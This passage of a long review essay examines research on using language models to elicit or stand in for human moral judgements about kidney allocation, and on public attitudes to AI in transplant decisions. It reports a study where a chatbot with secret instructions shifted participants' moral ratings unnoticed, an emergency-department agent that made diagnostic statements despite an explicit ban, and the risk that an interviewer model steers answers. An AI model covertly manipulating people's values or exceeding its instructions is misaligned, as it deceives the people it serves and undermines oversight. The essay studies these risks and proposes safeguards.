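Among people, 17.3 per cent of answers went against the majority. The models departed from their own usual answers much less often, from 6.2 per cent of the time for Claude 3.5 Haiku down to 0.2 per cent (two answers out of 840) for Llama 3.3. The comparison is a little unfair, because the human figure comes from many people, and a single person might also give the same answer sixty times. But sixty runs of one model are closer to one opinion counted sixty times than to the opinions of sixty people, so a researcher who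 treated them as a survey would conclude that hardly anybody disagrees.

The models mostly chose the same patient as the human majority when the patients differed only in age or drinking. They matched people less well on dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the patient with fewer dependents, and GPT-4o preferred the patient with more but stopped matching people once age and drinking also varied. On the eight patients from Freedman and colleagues' survey, people put age ahead of drinking, while many models did the reverse. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of the other features.

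Dickerson and colleagues also tested models on the easy and hard pairs of patients from the study of response stability. The models matched people on the easy pairs, where a survey was least needed. On several hard pairs, most models favoured the patient most people had rejected, and they gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and to working hours, a feature that most of the interviewed Americans had wanted to ignore. The models rarely chose to flip a coin when given the option, and rewording it as "I need more information" made little difference to most of them.

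### Training on human choices

These models date from 2024 and 2025 and had no special training for the task. Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four smaller models, training them further on 30 choices from each of 132 people, and tested them on ten more choices from each person. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58 to 77 per cent correct when people had to pick a patient, and from 45 to 66 per cent when they could also flip a coin.

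After fine-tuning, the models favoured lighter drinkers and patients with dependents about as often overall as people did, and they began to flip coins. But more than 60 per cent of their coin flips fell on choices where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had flipped. People flipped a coin about 30 per cent of the time in the earlier study by McElfresh and colleagues. At that rate, a model flipping at random would be wrong on about 70 per cent of its flips, so the trained models may have learned only a little about what makes people hesitate.

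This is partly because the training examples described the patients but not the person choosing, so a model couldn't predict both choices when two people disagreed about the same pair. Giving a model a few of one person's choices as examples didn't recover that person's preferences either. A decision tree scored 78 per cent on the same data, so fine-tuning brought a language model up to the level of existing methods, and it still required a human survey. Fine-tuning might be more useful for cases described in ordinary sentences, which a decision tree can't read, but this experiment described each patient with only three numbers.

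### Responsible, but not last in line

Newer models don't seem to be converging on human answers. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models using the scenarios from the 2024 experiments on patients with and without unhealthy habits. It tested seven of the models both with and without a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, for a total of 19 versions.

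The models and the human participants gave almost the same average rating for responsibility for the habit, 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5 respectively, but they differed over who should get the kidney. Of the human participants, 67.6 per cent gave it to the patient without the habit. Models that reasoned before answering chose that patient 9.4 per cent of the time, and the other models did so 24.7 per cent of the time. Most versions nearly always left the choice to chance. When asked whether it would be unfair to decide on the basis of the habit, the models averaged 5.6 on a seven-point scale and people averaged 3.9.

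This seems to contradict the earlier result, in which models avoided the coin flip. To check whether wording explained the difference, Hosseini and colleagues changed "decide randomly" to "flip a coin", and the models still randomised. They attribute this to the scenarios, in which the patients are identical apart from the habit, and the habit makes no difference to how well the transplant will go. If a model disregards the habit, it has no basis for choosing between the patients. The earlier pairs nearly always differed in some other way.

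Having the models write out their reasoning raised their responsibility ratings in five of the seven model families but did not bring their allocations closer to people's. In most cases where a model rated the patient highly responsible and then chose at random, its written reasoning mentioned the responsibility but gave equal treatment as the reason to disregard it. Whether the patient could have known the risks also affected the models' answers much more than people's.

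The models' answer, a lottery, may well be the morally better one. Plenty of ethicists would agree with it, as did the 29 per cent of participants who also chose it. But a hospital that had polled the models would have wrongly concluded that the public wants a lottery. A hospital that wants to argue for a lottery should do so openly and not present the proposal as a survey result.

Language models can't answer in place of doctors any more easily than in place of the public. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 clinical dilemmas with two defensible options each, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or letting them go home. Two physicians reviewed every case. Twenty-five physicians then answered each dilemma once, and 12 models answered it ten times each.

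In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70 per cent of the physicians chose the same option. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82 per cent of cases, and the little variation in its answers was unrelated to how divided the physicians were. Each physician answered only once, so their own consistency is unknown. The models' explanations usually included values on both sides but ended with the same option as before.

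Chandak and colleagues also estimated how much weight each model and physician gave to the four principles of medical ethics, with a method much like the linear models of kidney choices. Eight of the 12 models fell within the range of the individual physicians. The other four, including GPT 5.2 and Grok 4, gave autonomy between 6 and 13 per cent of the weight, compared with 44 per cent for the physicians as a group. The exact ranking of the principles is uncertain, because only two models kept the same order of all four when other physicians relabelled which option served which principle. The list of models furthest from the physicians stayed much the same.

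A model whose answers fall within the range of physicians' answers resembles one doctor with firm opinions. A patient who dislikes a doctor's priorities can ask for a second opinion, but if every hospital in a country used the same model, they would all apply the same priorities.

### The same verdict for other reasons

Even if a model always gave the majority's answer, its reasons might differ from theirs. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to judge 500 short moral scenarios and, for most types of scenario, to choose their reasons from a list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88 to 89 per cent of the verdicts.

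In one scenario, somebody says they don't have to pay cash at a toll booth because they stole the car. All the people and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three people called it irrelevant, since thieves owe the toll like anyone else, but all the models called it morally wrong. Across scenarios of this type, people's most common reason was that the excuse was irrelevant (38 per cent), while the leading models' was that it was morally wrong (57 per cent). The models also mentioned broken promises much less often than people did.

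Machidon and colleagues report low overlap between the moral principles that people and models selected, at 0.35 for everyday wrongdoing, where 1 would mean identical lists. But the overlap between two people was only 0.42. The difference in which reasons are common among people and among models is better evidence that the two diverge, though it rests on five annotators from a similar Central European background. The reasons a model gives may also not be what produced its verdict, and the same may be true of the reasons people give aloud.

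A model might learn people's answers about waiting time for a kidney but not their reasons. It could then predict every answer in a survey correctly and still choose wrongly between Anna and Ben if their case differed from those in the survey.

### Letting the model ask

An AI interviewer avoids most of these problems because the answers still come from people. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test so far in *Can AI interview?*. They randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat about asking for help with their studies, with either a human interviewer or a small language model. Both kinds of interviewer followed the same guide, and the students knew which they had.

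Interviews by the AI and by humans both had a median length of about 28 minutes, but the AI asked 31 questions on average and the human interviewers asked 14. The AI took three seconds to produce a question, while the human interviewers took 39 seconds to read and type. Students wrote 65 per cent more in total for the AI, though less per answer. Two coders who did not know whether the interviewer was an AI or a human rated how specific the answers were on a five-point scale. The average was 3.6 for the AI and 3.8 for the human interviewers. That difference could be due to chance, but with so few students, the true human advantage could be as large as 0.7 points.

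Five of the 20 students interviewed by the AI skipped questions, 22 times in total, while none of the 21 interviewed by a human did. Guven and colleagues can't say why. It may be easier to refuse a machine, or the students may have grown tired of its probing. In an interview about who should get a kidney, a skipped question could be a loss if the participant was avoiding a hard thought, or a gain if they were declining to invent an opinion to please the interviewer.

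The human interviewers had some training but were not experts, and they interviewed by typing, so participants could not hear or see them. The model was also very small by current standards, with seven billion parameters, and on the first day it malfunctioned so badly that the researchers discarded its four interviews. A current model would probably ask better questions, but it is unknown whether it would match a skilled interviewer working in person.

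Larger studies suggest that people will talk to AI interviewers, with some reluctance. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to interviews with human recruiters or AI voice agents. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, and they offered jobs to 12 per cent more of the applicants interviewed by the AI than of those interviewed by humans. However, job applicants have a stronger reason to give full answers than members of the public discussing kidney allocation. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) reports that survey respondents rated an AI interviewer above the midpoint for clarity and impartiality, and that speaking and typing produced different kinds of answers. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 25 of 66 respondents leaned towards a human interviewer, 13 leaned towards the AI, and the rest were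 in the middle. Some complained of generic or repeated questions.

### Five questions in the emergency department

*Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations* (Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues, 2026) tested a voice agent on a tablet with 55 emergency department patients, whose average age was 74. Kidney patients are older and sicker than students, so this group is closer to the people a hospital would need to reach. The agent asked five questions in about five minutes, including what a good day looks like and what would matter most if time became short. Forty-nine patients finished, and 46 found the conversation acceptable. On a five-point scale of how well they felt heard, patients gave the agent 4.25 and their doctors 4.49, a difference that could be due to chance.

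In one conversation the agent made diagnostic statements, although it had been instructed not to discuss diagnosis, prognosis or treatment. In two others it got stuck repeating a question. Rahman and colleagues traced these faults to the way the software stored the conversation, fixed it early in the trial, and saw no more of them. But about 32 conversations without a fault are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 9 per cent. The agent also told patients in tears that it completely understood, which doctors learn not to say. Research staff sat with every patient, which made the trial safer but may also have raised the ratings.

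The trial measured whether patients accepted the conversation. It did not measure whether the agent recorded their values correctly, which matters more for allocation research. A patient who has just heard an invented diagnosis of heart failure may give a different answer about who should get priority than they otherwise would.

A less direct method is to watch people decide and let a model describe what they seem to care about. De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025), in *Beyond Value Elicitation*, had ten people play a role-playing game about digital privacy, in two groups with a researcher as game master. The players played as themselves and faced eight dilemmas. In one, a concierge interrupts their investigation to ask for help setting up an email account. The players kept diaries of their reasons, regrets and disagreements, and discussed the game afterwards.

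GPT-4o then turned each player's diary and discussion, along with the researcher's notes, into a written moral profile. To test the profiles, De Ninno and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the players' own answers to ten new yes-or-no dilemmas. The check is sensible but small, since guessing would get about five out of ten right. Players could also consult ChatGPT during the game, so a profile might partly describe advice from the same kind of model.

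The game could be adapted to kidney allocation by making the players a hospital committee that has to face the families of the patients it turns down. Players would see a rule's consequences before being asked to endorse it. They would also influence one another, as members of any forum do, so anyone building a profile of a player would have to separate that player's own view from the most vocal player's.

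### When the interviewer changes the answer

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a chatbot can shift a person's moral judgement. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue for leniency if the person's rating was above 5 and for strictness if below. For the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs.

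Among the 26 people with complete ratings in both directions, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when the chatbot argued for strictness and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 when it argued for leniency. The effect sizes (Cohen's d, where 0.8 counts as large) were 1.58 and 0.74. Two weeks later the averages were 4.7 and 7.0. The further change after the first day was not statistically significant, although Teng and colleagues describe the effects as growing stronger. Ratings of acts that people had not discussed barely changed, and the chatbot had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the offender.

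Part of such a pattern could arise without persuasion. If someone's first rating is unusually high, the next is likely to be lower anyway, and the chatbot always pushed extreme ratings towards the middle. The researchers report that further analyses ruled this out. A harder problem here is that the comparison chats were on an unrelated topic. Five minutes of neutral questions about the manager might also have changed people's ratings, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of thinking about the case.

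Participants found the persuasive and the neutral chatbot equally likeable and convincing, so the researchers conclude that participants didn't notice the attempt to persuade them. The ratings are indirect evidence, but they suggest that an interviewer could try to influence people without their noticing.

A model conducting interviews could persuade people through its choice of follow-up questions, even though nobody would instruct it to. For example, a model that favours lotteries might ask "Is that really the patient's fault?" whenever someone counts heavy drinking against a patient, but ask nothing when someone says drinking should not matter. No study has yet looked for this in kidney interviews, but it would be worth checking because the models in Hosseini and colleagues' tests firmly favoured chance.

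Telling people what they think can also change their answers. Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, gave people random statements about their values and said an AI had worked them out. Participants then chose between pairs of kidney patients. In each pair, one patient would live longer and the other had more dependents.

In the first study, 91 people made ten choices, received the false feedback, and made the same ten choices again. The feedback had no detectable effect, perhaps because they had already settled on a rule. In the next two studies, with 322 and 369 people, the feedback came before any choices. The table shows the average share of choices that favoured the patient who would live longer.

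| What participants heard about themselves | Second study | Third study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 45% | 40% |
| AI: you care more about life expectancy | 56% | 45% |
| AI: you care more about dependents | 40% | 42% |
| Expert psychologists: you care more about life expectancy | not tested | 60% |
| Expert psychologists: you care more about dependents | not tested | 42% |

Chan and colleagues' main finding, according to their poster, is that even fake feedback from an AI can influence moral judgements, but the full results are weaker than that. The 11-point rise in the second study narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, the 5-point rise in the third was well short of it, and feedback about dependents had no detectable effect. The only clear effect came from feedback attributed to psychologists. The studies date from 2020, when few people had ever had a conversation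 with an AI. People who now ask one for advice every day might give its feedback more or less weight, and the experiment would be easy to repeat.

Interviewers often give this kind of feedback unintentionally. For example, "So waiting time matters most to you" is an assessment of the person's views. If the model has misunderstood those views, the assessment is false, but some people might accept it anyway, as some participants did in the choice-blindness experiments.

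### Keeping the interviewer's views out

The simplest safeguard is to give the model less to do. In Guven and colleagues' system, the researchers write the main questions, and the model may only rephrase them, skip those the person has already answered and ask follow-ups. It is instructed to ask one thing at a time, avoid leading questions and accept a refusal. In an interview about kidney allocation, the model should also take every medical fact from a sheet that clinicians have checked, and say that it can't answer when the sheet doesn't cover a question. Instructions are not enough, because the emergency department's agent broke an explicit ban. A separate program could check each message before the participant sees it, and a person should read a sample of the transcripts for questions that favour one answer.

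As with group discussions, participants should choose in private before and after talking to the model, and again some weeks later. The model should not show participants any summary of their views until they have made the last choice.

None of this shows whether the interviewer affected people's choices. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different interviewers, such as two unrelated language models and a plain written form, and compare the choices. If 50 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of another pick patient A, the interviewer is probably influencing the result. Reliably detecting a gap of that size takes almost 400 people in each group, which is too many for human interviewers who need half a year to interview twenty. It is feasible with an AI interviewer, so researchers could measure its influence more thoroughly than anyone has measured a human interviewer's.

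The comparison is only useful if the interviewer stays the same throughout. Companies update their models without notice, which could change the questions halfway through a study. Guven and colleagues therefore recommend running an open model on the researchers' own computers, which also keeps patients' answers private. A different model, or preferably a person, should write up the answers. Otherwise the same bias could affect both the follow-up questions and the account of what people said.

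## What part do people want an AI to play in allocation?

Someone who would let a computer sort a waiting list might still object to a computer choosing who gets a kidney. Whether people want AI in organ allocation therefore depends on what the AI would do. It could play at least four roles, and each requires something different from the judgements that researchers collect:

| Role | Example | What people's judgements must supply |
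| --- | --- | --- |
| Applying rules | A computer ranks the waiting list by a published formula | The features in the formula and their weights |
| Breaking ties | An exchange has two equally large sets of swaps | An order of priority among patients, and a view of what counts as a tie |
| Advising or checking | A program warns a surgeon that a choice is out of line with the surgeon's usual ones | A model of that surgeon, or of a group the surgeon trusts, with reasons and some measure of doubt |
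| Deciding alone | A program picks the patient and nobody reviews the choice | All of the above, answers for unusual cases, and agreement that nobody needs to review them |

The US waiting list already uses computers in the first role. Freedman and colleagues designed their exchange program for the second, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose the third. If a tie-breaking program also treated sets of 100 and 99 transplants as tied, its designers would need to know whether people would give up a transplant to favour younger patients.

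### An impartial helper

At the end of their interviews on kidney allocation, Keswani and colleagues asked whether an AI could help medical professionals with these decisions. Thirteen of the 20 participants thought it could be useful, and 17 wanted caution and human oversight. Eight described an AI that would filter patients by preset criteria or carry out a strategy that experts had chosen, and six thought a human should make the final decision. The question was about helping, so participants had little reason to consider an AI that decides alone.

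Participants disagreed about whether an AI's lack of emotion was an advantage. Three worried about their own biases, such as favouring patients with dependents because of their experience as parents, and hoped an AI would be more objective. Another wanted a computer to do "the cold math" so as not to feel guilty about the result. But one participant feared that a system without empathy might stop treating a patient's life as valuable.

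The participant who hoped to avoid guilt also wanted human oversight, but the overseer would presumably feel responsible for any decision they allowed.

### What 172 people thought about livers

In *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023) surveyed 172 British adults online. They found that 69.2 per cent considered AI in liver allocation at least slightly acceptable, compared with 84.3 per cent for AI in medicine generally. But 87.2 per cent wanted a transplant committee to be able to override the AI, so at least four fifths of those who found AI acceptable in liver allocation must also have wanted the override.

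Most participants expected an AI to be less biased (82 per cent) and more consistent (89 per cent) than humans. However, 73.3 per cent thought it less likely to consider the nuances of a case, and 61.6 per cent thought it would dehumanise health care. Of these four beliefs, the belief about dehumanisation best predicted how acceptable people found the AI.

When participants divided 100 points among five qualities of a decision-maker, they gave the most to accuracy, followed by impartiality, consistency, interpretability and empathy. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues take this as implicit support for AI. But people who put empathy last may still want a human involved, as the answers about dehumanisation suggest. Accuracy also has a clear meaning when a program predicts survival or applies fixed weights, but it doesn't determine how much weight survival should get.

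Participants split on how the AI should get its values. About 70 people preferred that it learn from previous human decisions, 60 preferred that someone program it with specific objectives, and 42 were neutral. With so few participants, a difference of about ten people is too small to mean much. Neither option quite describes a model trained on elicited judgements, which record what people think should be done rather than what committees did. A model trained only on previous decisions would continue any unfairness in them, so a designer who wanted to improve access for a neglected group would have to add an objective.

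The survey also tested whether people want an AI to follow different principles from a human. Half the participants judged which of 13 factors a transplant committee should consider, and the other half judged the same factors for an AI. The two groups' answers differed very little. Designers may therefore be able to use judgements collected for human committees, at least as a starting point.

About 18 respondents (10.5 per cent) agreed that they would be less likely to donate organs if an AI helped allocate livers. The survey didn't establish whether they would have donated otherwise, but even a small actual fall in donation could cause more deaths than better allocation would prevent.

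### An AI or a human?

Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues deliberately didn't ask people to compare the AI with a human decision-maker, and they acknowledge that this may have made the answers more favourable to the AI. When researchers do offer the comparison, people often choose the human. In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) asked nationally representative samples in six countries about ten decisions, most involving serious risks. A strong majority in every country preferred a human to decide. The American Society of Transplant Surgeons (ASTS) similarly reports in its *General population survey results* that the public trusts clinicians more than systems.

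But the preference for human decision-makers isn't universal. In *Ruled by robots* (2022), Chugunova and Luhan report a laboratory experiment on redistributing money in which more than 60 per cent of participants preferred an algorithm. A 2018 study by Max Kramer and colleagues, cited by Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues, found opinion on kidney allocation fairly evenly split. These results may differ because people are comparing the algorithm with different humans. A patient on a national waiting list may have reason to think of a trusted family doctor, or of a stranger who might favour somebody else.

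### Accuracy or an explanation

Most survey participants answer within minutes. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on two citizens' juries that had five days. In February 2019, 18 people in Manchester and another 18 in Coventry heard from expert witnesses, questioned them and discussed four possible uses of AI. In each case they chose among three systems:

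- an expert system, less accurate than human experts, that explained its reasoning fully
- a random forest, as accurate as human experts, that gave a partial explanation
- a deep learning system, more accurate than human experts, that gave no explanation.

For kidney transplants, 33 of the 36 jurors chose the most accurate system, which did not explain its decisions, and 31 chose it for diagnosing strokes. Only nine chose it for recruiting staff and eight for criminal justice. The jurors thought a rejected job applicant could use an explanation to do better next time, while a kidney patient mainly needed a transplant that worked.

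The kidney scenario was about matching organs to patients, where a better prediction can prevent a rejected organ. Deciding whether a parent should come before someone who has waited longer is a different problem. One juror's remark, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won," applies only to patients who get the kidney, and those who don't are the most likely to want an explanation.

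The organisers also chose the accuracy levels to make the trade-off clear, and did not claim that real systems perform this way. In the studies of kidney choices, simple weighted models predicted people's answers about as well as more complicated ones, so a designer may not have to give up much accuracy to explain the moral part of a decision. A hospital could use a complicated model to forecast survival and a published formula to determine how much survival counts. The jurors' vote would support using the complicated model, but it would not justify keeping the formula secret.

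### Patients and professionals

Patients seem to want much the same as the public, although few studies have asked them about allocation itself. *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems* (Sassi, Eickmann and colleagues, 2026) reports on 36 interviews at a German transplant centre, 21 of which included a relative or other support person. The interviews concerned an AI that estimates a patient's risk of losing a transplanted kidney within about a year. Participants welcomed the warnings but wanted doctors to make the final decisions, and in 28 interviews they worried about losing the human touch. Some thought an AI might be more attentive than a doctor with no time. All these patients already had a transplant, and someone still waiting might care less about talking with a doctor and more about getting a kidney.

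Many patients also know little about AI. In a French survey, *Assessing knowledge and perception of artificial intelligence in solid organ transplantation*, 218 patients rated their knowledge of AI at 2.4 out of 10 on average, and 92 health professionals rated theirs at 3.8. Only 20 of the patients knew of any use of AI in transplantation. Patients' opinions could change considerably once they learn which of the four roles a hospital plans to give AI.

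Professional bodies favour the advisory role. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) sets out the position that the European Society for Organ Transplantation published in April. It says that AI should augment human expertise rather than replace it, and that patients, professionals and the public should take part at every stage of development. A working group of clinicians, ethicists, data scientists, patients and others agreed on the wording through discussion, without a formal vote. In the United States, The Alliance's *News Center* invited professionals to respond by 30 September 2026 to a survey that will inform national guidance.

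The European position is sensible, but "augment" is a broad term. A program could augment a surgeon's judgement by recommending one patient or by listing the arguments for five, and the second would leave the surgeon with much more work to do.

### Why automate a moral decision at all?

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg observe that many people react with horror to an AI deciding who lives, though they accept AI that diagnoses disease. They suggest this is because a moral choice, unlike a diagnosis, may have no correct answer, and because an AI can't know what it is like to be a patient fighting to stay alive. Training a model on human judgements partly meets the first objection, because researchers can check the model against what people think. It does less to meet the second, because even if a model can predict what a compassionate person would choose, patients may want someone who understands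 what the decision means for them.

Conitzer (2024) begins *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* with another objection, that nobody has a precise and widely accepted theory of ethics to program. A crude rule to maximise welfare might recommend killing one patient to supply organs to several others. He thinks learning from human judgements is the most promising alternative, but concedes that those judgements are imperfect too. He then gives seven reasons why people might automate moral decisions anyway, without claiming that these reasons outweigh the risks.

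Some of his reasons apply only weakly to kidney allocation. Speed can justify automation in a car that is about to crash, but a hospital has about an hour to answer a first kidney offer, which leaves time for a person to review the advice. Scale is a better reason, because no committee could rank 97,000 people again for every donor. A computer has to do the ranking, and people can review a sample of the results.

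The argument for using AI to offset human weakness applies to the surgeon woken at 3 a.m. A model of his own judgements could warn him when he makes an unusual choice. The model would be more consistent than he is, but it could also consistently repeat his biases, and he may have information that it lacks. Anagnostides and colleagues acknowledge that experienced clinicians notice subtle signs of urgency that the official categories don't capture. The surgeon can use that knowledge if the model only warns him, but not if it makes the decision automatically.

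Conitzer argues that in kidney exchange, the moral choice is hard to separate from the calculation. Suppose a pool contains 20 places where either of two patients could receive a kidney, and each choice is independent of the others. There are then more than a million possible combinations. A committee can't look at them all, so a computer would have to draw up a shortlist for the committee to choose from. If the computer had no information about what the committee valued, it might leave the best combination off the list.

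Automation can also make decisions harder to corrupt. Researchers can test a program for bias on thousands of invented patients, and nobody can bribe it to favour a particular patient. Conitzer points out that human review threatens this advantage, because anyone who can overrule the program can do so for a bad reason. Never overruling it would also be dangerous, so he suggests allowing an override only when a large majority of human judges agree. That would give the participants in the liver survey the override they wanted and make it hard for one person to abuse, but the judges would have to convene before the organ deteriorated.

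### Does the final say remain a real check?

A person who can overrule a program may not notice when they should. Kourounis and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer's advice over other evidence, especially among clinicians who are inexperienced or short of time. A surgeon who is short of time at 3 a.m. is therefore least likely to question advice when it seems most useful.

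Wrong advice from an AI can greatly reduce doctors' accuracy. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced classified about 80 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82 per cent to under half. A hospital can eventually discover these mistakes because mammograms have correct answers, but no later test result will reveal that a surgeon accepted bad moral advice about choosing between two patients.

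Explanations may not solve the problem. Kourounis and colleagues cite evidence that an explanation can make clinicians more confident in wrong advice. They also worry that doctors who rely on AI will lose skills or never acquire them, and recommend regular practice without it.

Another approach is to send people only the difficult cases. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, built a system that recommends whether to offer a kidney outside the normal waiting-list order because it might otherwise go to waste. Their system estimates the chance, p, that a patient will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. It then compares two expected costs:

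cost of keeping to the list = 1 − p

cost of skipping the list = β × p

β measures how bad it is to skip the list needlessly, compared with keeping to it when the kidney is hard to place. Pollack and colleagues set β at 0.5 in their main analysis. If p is 60 per cent, keeping to the list has an expected loss of 0.4 and skipping it has an expected loss of 0.3, so the system recommends skipping. If β were 1, the expected loss from skipping would be 0.6, and the system would recommend keeping to the list. Choosing β therefore requires a moral judgement about fairness and waste, which elicitation could supply.

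The system makes a recommendation only if the whole range of plausible values for p favours the same action. On past data it settled 93.5 per cent of cases and deferred the rest to human review. A more complex model stood in for the reviewers, so the study doesn't show how well people would handle those cases. More importantly, the system defers when its forecast is uncertain, whether or not the moral question is hard. It could forecast with certainty that a kidney will be difficult to place, even when the patients who lose their turn have a strong complaint. Pollack and colleagues cite evidence that people who receive kidneys out of order differ socially and economically from other recipients, and a reviewer who saw only the deferred cases could miss such a pattern.

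Hospitals could test whether clinicians check a program's recommendations before accepting them. Clinicians could record their own choice before seeing the program's, which would show how often the advice changes their minds. A low rate of overruling is hard to interpret alone, because the advice could be good or the clinicians could be reading it carelessly. To tell which, a hospital could add invented cases with an obvious fault, such as a recommendation based on the wrong patient's records, and count how many the clinicians catch. It should run these tests in a simulation, so that a missed fault can't send a real kidney to the wrong person.
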